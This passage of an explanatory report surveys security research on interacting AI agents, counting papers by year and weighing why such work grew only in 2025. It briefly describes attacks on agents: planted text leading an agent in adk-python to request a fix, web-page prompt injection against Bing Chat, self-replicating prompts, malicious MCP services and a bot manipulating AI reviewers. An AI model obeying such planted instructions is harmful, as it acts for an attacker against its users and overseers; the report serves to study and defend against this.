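PYMNTS's *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent*, a company announcement, describes a payment system of this kind. The owner approves the exact terms on their own device, and the agent carries the signed request to the seller. If the agent changes the amount or recipient, the signature becomes invalid. Like Hardy's capabilities, the approval both identifies and authorises the action. With a similar system in adk-python, planted text could still have made the public agent request a fix, but the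 privileged agent would not have started without a maintainer's signature.

An attacker could still use a false review record to persuade a maintainer to sign, since a signature proves what someone approved but not that they understood it. Long chains of agents are harder to protect, because a task may change each time an agent summarises it or splits it up. Yang and colleagues describe proposals for carrying a user's permission through several agents. They consider it an open problem to preserve the permission's purpose and limits through such changes, or to withdraw it once it has spread.

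## How much research there was, and when it appeared

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, May 2025) described research on the security of interacting agents as "both neglected and scattered across disciplines". By then there were more than 10,000 papers on attacking and defending AI, but most dealt with one model at a time. Whether there was "little research" on attacks between AI systems depends on which papers one counts and what one compares the total with.

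### Twenty years of attacks on single models

Research on attacks against systems that learn from data is called adversarial machine learning. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, traces it to 2004, the year of Graham-Cumming's talk on spam filters. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference then known as NIPS, hosted a workshop on the subject in 2007. Many people nevertheless date the field to 2014, when a well-known paper showed that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

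Security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept the longest-running count, a list of adversarial-example papers. Carlini (2018) put the total at more than 1,000 in a reading guide last updated in November 2019. The list had 13,697 entries when Carlini stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at the university trained a classifier on those entries and now uses it to find new papers every week.

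| Period | Papers added | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Up to November 2019 | More than 1,000 | – |
| November 2019 to September 2025 | Roughly 12,000 | Roughly 175 |
| September 2025 to 1 September 2026 | 2,806 | About 240 |

The last two rows are not strictly comparable, because a program chose the papers in the last one. In tests, the program scored a relevant paper above an irrelevant one 99.8% of the time, but Waseda University lists every paper that scores at least 40%, so some entries probably do not belong. The list also covers jailbreaks, poisoned training data and prompt injection, as well as altered images. At least three of the 226 papers for August 2026 are about systems of several agents, so the research on single models overlaps with the research on groups.

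Other counts suggest a similar scale. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports over 3,000 attack and defence papers since its authors' first survey. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a test of whether AI can break published defences, drew on a search of 612,495 papers from ten years of the preprint server arXiv. An automatic filter left just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and a language model picked out 1,652 of these as possible defence papers.

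One widely available set of yearly figures is less reliable. Dark Reading's *Expect an Increase in Attacks on AI Systems* cites the company Adversa as counting 56 papers on AI security in 2016 and more than 1,500 in 2019. The same article puts the total for the whole decade at nearly 2,000, which would leave fewer than 500 for all the other years, so the 2019 figure may be a running total. Adversa's breakdown by subject is more useful. In it, 65% of the papers were about vision, 18% about data analysis, 13% about language and 4% about autonomy, with no category for attacks between AI systems.

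In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) classified the works cited in 16 review articles from leading security conferences and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Attack papers began to outnumber defence papers around 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021. Both numbers fall after 2022, which Zhang attributes to the time it takes for reviews to cite new papers.

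The ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews one includes. One review of attacks that need no access to a model's internals cites 34 attack papers for every defence paper, while reviews of a defensive technique cite more defence papers than attack papers. In 15 other surveys for which Zhang could calculate a ratio, the average was 2.15 to 1. The ratio also varies by type of conference. Among the works cited in the 16 reviews, security conferences published 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, while AI conferences published 332 attack papers and 297 defence papers.

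### A name for the field

Researchers were studying attacks between AI systems before the subject had a name. Gleave and colleagues published their robot study in 2019, and Perez and colleagues had one language model attack another in 2022. Schroeder de Witt dates the introduction of "multi-agent security" to a 2023 NeurIPS workshop, 16 years after the conference held a workshop on attacks against machine learning.

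In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report by Lewis Hammond and 43 co-authors, including Gleave. Schroeder de Witt, another co-author, describes it as an early overview of the field.

Schroeder de Witt's own paper followed in May and proposed a definition of multi-agent security. Under this definition, the field covers threats that arise or grow because agents interact, either by exchanging messages or by changing something they share, such as a market. It also covers defences against those threats and the performance a system gives up to be secure. The paper originally had one author, but Yang and colleagues list 24 when they cite it.

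The complaint was as much that the research was scattered as that it was neglected, because older fields had studied parts of the problem for decades. Research on groups with faulty or hostile members, the source of the one-third limit for voting agents, goes back to 1982. Game theorists had studied how to place guards when an attacker can observe the defender's habits. In their models, the defender commits to a random schedule, and the attacker then chooses the best target given the odds. Los Angeles International Airport began using such a model in 2007.

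These methods do not transfer directly to language-model agents. Conventional distributed systems exchange messages in fixed formats, while agents can send each other any text. Schroeder de Witt points out that nobody yet knows how much performance such agents would have to give up for security or privacy.

### Works on several agents, by year

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues published the fullest count for language-model agents. They searched major security, AI and language-processing conferences and scholarly indexes, then followed citations backwards and forwards. Of the 197 works on their final list, 115 had passed peer review or had at least ten citations by a fixed date. They use the other 82 mainly to show where the field may be heading.

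Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on AI agents in general in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*. They searched six databases for work from 2022 to 2026 and selected 66 studies, leaving out attacks on chatbots that involved no agent. They then looked more closely at 22 studies that had each tested at least one attack and released some code, prompts or data. Others can use this material to inspect the methods, but Baek and colleagues did not repeat the experiments, so their review does not confirm the results.

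The table dates each source by the year given in the review that cites it. The figures for Yang and colleagues cover all 199 entries in their reference list.

| Year | Yang and colleagues: all references | Baek and colleagues: single-agent studies | Baek and colleagues: multi-agent studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 2025 | 59 | 6 | 2 |
| 2026 | 132 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 199 | 16 | 6 |

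The growth in the first column is real but somewhat exaggerated. Yang and colleagues usually cite the published version of a paper, which can appear long after the preprint. For example, they list both *Prompt Infection*, from 2024, and the 2025 study by Lupinacci and colleagues under 2026. Even if 20 of the later entries dated from 2024 or earlier, those years would account for only 14% of the list.

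Baek and colleagues' sample includes two multi-agent studies from each of the last three years, so it shows no growth. But six studies are too few to establish a trend, and the sample excludes an unknown number of others that did not release their materials. Five of the six are also in Yang and colleagues' list, so the totals cannot be added together. That list is the fullest count, but it omits the sixth, a 2024 study of agents that debate each other.

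Baek and colleagues also examined 11 benchmarks, or standard sets of tests for comparing systems. Ten of them test single agents, and the largest of these draws on 1.8 million attacks against 22 models. The other benchmark, TAMAS, has 300 adversarial tasks for teams of agents.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a broader collection of 274 papers, though not all of them are about attacks on agents. Some cover agents that look for software bugs or respond to break-ins. The survey describes communication between agents as "largely understudied" in benchmarks, which more often cover malicious user requests and tool outputs. It found that systems with several agents were a substantial but secondary part of the research as a whole, and that self-spreading prompts were among the attacks that existing defences covered least.

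Research on robots shows the same pattern. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to 15 August 2026. They sorted the records by twelve places where an attack can enter, such as a robot's cameras, its memory or its motor commands. Communication between machines accounts for four of the 58 attack records (6.9%). They warn that the number of papers on a type of attack measures how much attention researchers give it, not how dangerous it is.

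### Fewer tests of defences than of attacks

Evaluations of multi-agent systems test attacks more often than defences. Yang and colleagues identified 44 works whose main purpose was to test security. Of these, 42 tested an attack or another failure, and only 16 of those also tested a defence. The other two measured privacy without an explicit attacker. In Baek and colleagues' sample of 22 studies, seven tested a defence, including two of the six that studied several agents.

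These figures are not directly comparable with Zhang's ratio, because Zhang sorted papers by their main contribution, while Yang and colleagues looked at what each evaluation tested. Their list of 197 works also includes many papers that propose defences, which are not among the 44 evaluations.

Attacks also outnumber defences in the robot review by Liu and colleagues, by 50 to 36, among studies that deal directly with robots controlled by large AI models. The review as a whole has slightly more defences than attacks, but many of those defences come from work on related systems, such as autonomous driving.

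The number of defence papers is also a poor measure of how well AI systems are protected. *AutoAdvExBench* reports that later analysis showed more than 30 peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples did not work.

### Attacks that the reviews leave out

None of these reviews treats attacks by one AI on another as a separate category. Yang and colleagues count systems in which several language-model agents interact, whoever the attacker is, so their list includes attacks by a person on a team of agents but not the robot and Go studies.

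Yang and colleagues' list also omits PAIR and the work of Perez and colleagues, in which one language model attacked another. Such automated jailbreaks normally count as research on single models, because there is only one target. Nobody has published a count of every paper in which one AI attacks another, but these omissions mean it would be larger than the number of such papers in the list, particularly for the years before 2025.

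### Research dates and release dates

The first popular frameworks for building agents, including AutoGPT, MetaGPT and AutoGen, appeared in 2023. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and Google announced its A2A protocol in April 2025.

| Year | Systems released or in use | Research on several agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First popular agent frameworks | NeurIPS workshop; one work in Yang and colleagues' list |
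| 2024 | MCP (November) | First studies of self-replicating prompts; seven works |
| 2025 | A2A (April) | Hammond's report (February); Schroeder de Witt's paper (May); 59 works |
| 2026 | About 40,000 active OpenClaw agents; Claude Code in more than 10,000 public GitHub workflows | 132 works, including several reviews |

The first studies came early, in 2023. One of them, which Baek and colleagues examined, showed that text on a web page could take control of AI applications, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. *Evil Geniuses*, the earliest work in Yang and colleagues' list, is from the same year. But the reference list contains only eight works from the first two years after the frameworks appeared, compared with 191 from 2025 and 2026.

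Researchers reacted faster to the new protocols. Baek and colleagues list a 2025 study of malicious MCP services, published within about a year of the protocol's release. Two larger MCP benchmarks, one of which used tools from 45 live servers, followed at conferences in 2026. A security benchmark for A2A also appeared at a 2026 conference, about a year after Google announced the protocol. Developers could build on both protocols before these tests existed. All three MCP studies tested single agents, so they did not examine how an attack might spread between agents.

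The available usage figures do not measure how many agents communicated with other agents. A GitHub workflow may contain only one agent, and an OpenClaw agent may deal mostly with its owner. As late as May 2025, Schroeder de Witt wrote that agents "will soon interact across internet platforms", though the same paper mentions early examples such as trading agents and assistants that schedule meetings for their users.

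Whether the research came late therefore depends on the kind of deployment. Developers could build teams of agents for a single company or user from 2023, but most security research on such teams came at least two years later. Contact between agents with different owners seems to have become common only later. For those systems, the 59 works from 2025 appeared at about the same time as the technology, or before it.

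### Was there little research?

There was very little research on AI systems attacking other AI systems compared with research on single models. Carlini's list grew by an average of more than 2,000 papers a year between late 2019 and September 2025, while Yang and colleagues cite seven works from 2024, a ratio of roughly 300 to 1. The ratio would still be about 75 to 1 if 20 more works from 2024 were listed under later years.

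The gap has narrowed but remains large. At the Waseda list's average rate, researchers published about 1,900 papers on adversarial machine learning in the first eight months of 2026. Yang and colleagues cite 132 works dated that year, a ratio of roughly 15 to 1. The Waseda list gained more papers in August 2026 alone than the 197 works in their entire review. Both comparisons somewhat exaggerate the difference, because Yang and colleagues selected works by hand for a narrower subject, while the Waseda list includes doubtful cases.

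In absolute terms, the subject stopped being neglected during 2025. Yang and colleagues compare their review of multi-agent security with 13 earlier ones, all from 2025 or 2026. The research may still be scattered, though. The reviews organise the subject in different ways, by type of communication, trust, governance or risk, and the 13 evaluations that calculated an attack success rate did not all count the same thing.

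By the end of 2022, researchers had already used AI systems to attack spam filters, simulated robots, Go programs and chatbots. Research was missing on what happens when agents with tools, memory and permissions pass work to each other.

Parts of that research are still limited. A comparison with a single agent would have been meaningless in 36 of the evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined. Only 12 of those 36 compared groups that differed in how their members interacted.

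Open systems, in which unfamiliar agents come and go, have been tested least. In 42 of the 44 evaluations, the group of agents was fixed before the test began. The other two let agents create new agents during the run, but under a single administrator. None let an agent from another organisation join partway through, as can happen when a new seller enters an online market.

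## Why the research came late

Security research on teams of agents began to grow quickly in 2025, about two years after the first popular tools for building such teams and six years after Gleave and colleagues' robot experiments. The delay has at least six possible explanations, and each implies a different date for the research.

| Possible reason | When the research should then have appeared |
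|---|---|
| The subject fell between fields | Early but in scattered pieces, with growth once someone connected the fields |
| There were few connected agents to attack | Soon after each kind of system came into use, and hardly at all before |
| Academics preferred attacks that are easy to define and measure | First on systems with a clear score, such as games, whether or not anyone relied on them |
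| Firms saw no incidents | After the first damaging attacks |
| Groups of agents are hard to test | After better test methods became available |
| Incentives were weak | After funders and companies began to pay for it |

### A subject between fields

Schroeder de Witt argues that several disciplines each studied part of the problem. AI security researchers concentrated on attacks against single models. AI safety researchers also studied mostly one system at a time, and whether it does what people want. Game theorists worked out the best strategies for attackers and defenders, while other researchers studied how agents develop when they train together. Neither approach is much help in understanding agents that meet only after training.

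Cryptographers know how parties that distrust one another can compute a result together without revealing their data. But in 2025 some of their tools did not yet work for the largest AI models. One example was zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ordinary cybersecurity relies on fixed message formats and access rules, and its specialists were slow to consider threats that arise when agents interact.

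Schroeder de Witt was proposing a new field and so had a reason to emphasise the gap, but others have described similar divisions. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that most work on protecting image classifiers developed without close links to older research on spam, malware and network intrusions. An engineer interviewed by Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* called computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields".

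Early research on attacks between AI systems was scattered across fields, but this explains the later growth less well. The workshop that gave the field its name took place in 2023, but Yang and colleagues list only seven works from 2024. The overviews by Hammond and Schroeder de Witt came out in the first half of 2025, probably too late to have inspired most of that year's papers. The boundaries between fields had existed for decades, so something else must have made researchers start crossing them.

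### Too few connected agents

The simplest explanation is that agents seldom interacted with one another until recently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a large increase in commercial and research interest in agents after January 2025. Most agents in use specialised in operating computers or writing software, which an agent can do for one user without interacting with anyone else's agent.

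Earlier agents may also have been too weak to be useful targets. GPT-4o, for example, failed at nearly all the harmless desktop tasks that Hagag and colleagues gave it. Self-replicating prompts also work only if the model copies text accurately.

This explanation works well for contact between agents with different owners. A security benchmark for A2A appeared about a year after the protocol, which is quick for academic research.

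The lack of systems in commercial use explains the delay less well for teams of AI agents that belong to one owner. AutoGen and MetaGPT have been freely available since 2023, so researchers could have attacked private copies before companies used them. Triedman and colleagues did so in 2025, though with better models than were available in 2023. Gleave and colleagues had earlier attacked simulated robots without waiting for anyone to use them.

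### Attacks that are easy to measure

Researchers may also have neglected groups of agents because other attacks were easier to define. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed papers on defending image classifiers and found that nearly all of them used the same rules. The attacker receives a random image *x* with the correct label *y* and may add a change δ to its pixels, provided that the size of the change, ‖δ‖, is no greater than a limit ε. The attacker then looks for the most damaging change:

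δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that maximises *L*(*x* + δ, *y*)

Here *L* measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The study reports how often the classifier gives a wrong answer after the change.

These rules make it easy to compare studies, but few real attackers follow them. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing case in which an attacker would need the change to be invisible. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to get past automatic filters, and their viewers tolerate the altered picture. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down.

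The size limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change. An attacker who can choose any picture may not need to alter one, since every classifier gets some ordinary pictures wrong. Many of the defences increased the number of these errors, which made this kind of attack easier.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) made a similar criticism of security research. (A gradient shows which small changes to an input would most increase a model's error.) They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by adversarial examples. A security company also gave them data on 9,000 samples from July 2022 that its phishing detector could not classify with confidence. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the detector's training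 data. The researchers examined a small number of the rest and found tricks that have been known for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues also report, in the slides for their conference talk, that 88 of 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 dealt with attacks on machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave any cost in dollars. Papers on attacks usually measured effort by the number of queries to the target, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first.

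Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) observe in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that most academic papers study a model on its own, although firms usually build their models into larger systems. This research habit is the most relevant to groups of agents, because a researcher who leaves out the rest of the system cannot see attacks that pass between its parts.

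Grosse and colleagues also asked 271 practitioners about who could access their models and data. Academic studies often assumed that attackers had too much access, for example that they could alter a larger share of the training data than an outsider could. But all six attacks considered in the survey were possible in some real systems, so the research still has some use despite its unrealistic assumptions.

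The order in which the research appeared is consistent with researchers preferring attacks they could measure clearly. Researchers could count wins in the robot and Go studies, and Perez and colleagues could count the answers that a classifier flagged. It is less obvious what to count when the target is a team of agents, because an attack may enter through one agent, change the memory of another and cause damage only when a third acts.

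However, more realistic research would not necessarily have covered attacks between agents any sooner. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to consider what an attack costs and how likely it is. In 2022 there were no known attacks on teams of language-model agents, so this advice would have given researchers little reason to study such attacks. Gilmer and colleagues accept work on future threats but prefer scenarios based on real situations. The robot study was not based on a real attacker, and it turned out to be useful partly because it did not apply such a test.

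Researchers may still prefer convenient measurements. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers spent a decade improving scores with defences that later tests broke, and that research on language models could repeat this pattern.

### Firms without incidents, tools or owners

Companies had little reason to ask for research on a threat they had not encountered. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, most in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. Only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, more worried about phishing and malware, said such attacks looked "futuristic".

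The study is best known for finding that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools, a figure given in its introduction. The detailed results exclude three government organisations that did not answer the question satisfactorily, and give 22 of 25, almost the same share. The interviewers also asked which of eleven attacks would do the most harm, but none of them involved one AI system attacking another.

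For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners in an anonymous survey whether anyone had ever got around their AI systems. About 17% said yes, but only five people described an attack on machine learning. Two of these were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Organisations that had experienced or expected an incident had more protective measures in place. This fits the idea that firms act after an attack, though the survey cannot establish the cause.

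Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why so few firms had defences. Nearly half did not know about attacks on machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place. The machine-learning and security teams often worked separately, and it was unclear who was responsible for protecting the models. Only one participant, who worked in defence intelligence, had received an assignment that took such attacks into account. The researchers recruited participants on a freelancing site, so the group may not be typical.

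Some of the missing incidents may have gone unnoticed. Hardly any of these participants had tested a model against an attacker before release, and none monitored their models for attacks afterwards. A lack of reports from such firms does not show that nobody has attacked them.

The World Economic Forum found that the share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of their AI tools rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026.

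The number of reported incidents is also much higher, but less certain. In a survey of 418 professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit organisation, 65% reported an incident involving an AI agent in the past year, and 82% had agents in their systems that they had not known about. The Alliance discloses that Token, a company that sells security for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. In another Alliance survey, 47% reported an incident. Such an incident could be an agent's own mistake, so neither figure shows how often one AI attacks another.

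Clear responsibility for AI agents' access is still rare. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports on a January 2026 survey of 228 professionals, most of them at organisations that used agents in core systems. Responsibility for how the agents log in and what they can reach was split within the organisations.

This helps explain why companies had few defences, but not when academics began their work. The number of papers rose sharply in 2025, before hackerbot-claw tried to manipulate AI reviewers in February 2026. Firms may still have slowed the research by keeping their systems closed. Apruzzese and colleagues note that researchers have trouble finding a real machine-learning system they are allowed to test. This is less of a problem for agents, because much of the software for building them is open source.

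### The difficulty of testing a group

A basic jailbreak test needs a model, a list of requests and a judge. To test a team of agents, a researcher also has to decide who can send messages to whom, what each agent remembers and which tools it can use. Five agents have 20 possible one-way connections, since each can write to four others. If every connection can be open or closed, there are 2²⁰ (just over a million) ways to link them, not counting the choice of models and tools.

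Yang and colleagues point out that these features often change together. If a second team has different connections and shares more memory, either could cause a difference in the attack's success.

It also takes many runs to show that interaction makes an attack more successful. Suppose that an attack works 30% of the time on a single agent and 40% of the time on a team. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

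*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.35 × 0.65 / 0.10² ≈ 357

independent runs of each, and every run of the team involves several agents. This cost may be one reason why so few evaluations include a run with a single agent.

Existing tests also make it hard to find out why an attack worked. Of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined, 20 recorded every step of a run, but only one of these showed explicitly which events depended on which. Only 18 of the 44 gave an exact number of agents. Some benchmarks let other researchers add attacks or teams, but they use different formats, so a part written for one needs an adapter to work in another.

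Slow attacks are even harder to study. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorted 116 papers by which part of the system is attacked and how long the attack takes. None of the benchmarks covered attacks that build up over several sessions, such as a false memory that changes an agent's behaviour weeks later. Most tests also use attacks written in advance, which can make a defence look better than it is, as happened at first with Lee and Tiwari's special marks.

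All of these problems remained in 2025, yet the number of papers rose. Difficulty therefore explains the quality of the research better than it explains the timing. It also did not prevent the early studies of pairs of systems, and some of those studies, like the robot study, were inexpensive.

### Rewards, publication and funding

Companies' reward programmes gave researchers little encouragement. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues recommended bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) and simpler arrangements for working with companies, which suggests that researchers found the existing ones inadequate. Two cases from 2026 show the same lack of encouragement, although they are too recent to have caused the earlier delay. Google paid nothing for the first flaw that Pillar reported in adk-python, and the attack called Friendly Fire fell outside both affected companies' policies for reporting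 security flaws.

Academic publishing did little to reward this work either. The 88 papers on attacks against machine learning made up 5.7% of those at the four security conferences, so even research on single models was a small part of the programme. AI conferences published more of this research. Papers on a new subject may also be harder to publish because there is no standard benchmark on which to show an improvement.

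The evidence on funding is thin because papers name their funders but seldom the amounts. The review by Yang and colleagues received support from an autumn 2025 Amazon research award and a 2026 Amazon competition on trustworthy software agents. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) acknowledges money from Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving, two philanthropic funders. These acknowledgements show that money was available by then, but not whether a lack of it had held researchers back in 2023. Funders may have become interested because the number of papers was already growing.

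### A comparison with research on single agents

Indifferent companies and a lack of money would have delayed research on all agents, including those that work alone. If research on agents in general came earlier, the main cause of the delay was probably specific to groups of agents.

Chu's collection covers the security of agents in general, and more than half of its 116 papers are from before 2025. This holds for either of the two totals it gives for papers from 2025 and the first four months of 2026, 53 and 44. The list by Yang and colleagues covers groups of agents, and only 4% of its works are dated before 2025, or about 14% with a generous allowance for late publication dates.

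The comparison is rough, because Chu used different rules for older and newer papers and included some work on the underlying models. The much smaller sample from Baek and colleagues shows hardly any difference. Still, the larger collections suggest that researchers began studying agents fairly quickly but took longer to study how agents interact.

The remaining explanations are the boundaries between fields, the preference for simple measurements, the difficulty of testing and the lack of connected agents. Only the last changed much around 2025, so it best explains why the research grew then. The other three probably explain much of the quiet period after 2023, when researchers could already have attacked teams of agents on their own computers.

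If the spread of connected agents drives the research, the first tests in which unfamiliar agents join partway through should come soon after systems that allow this become more common.
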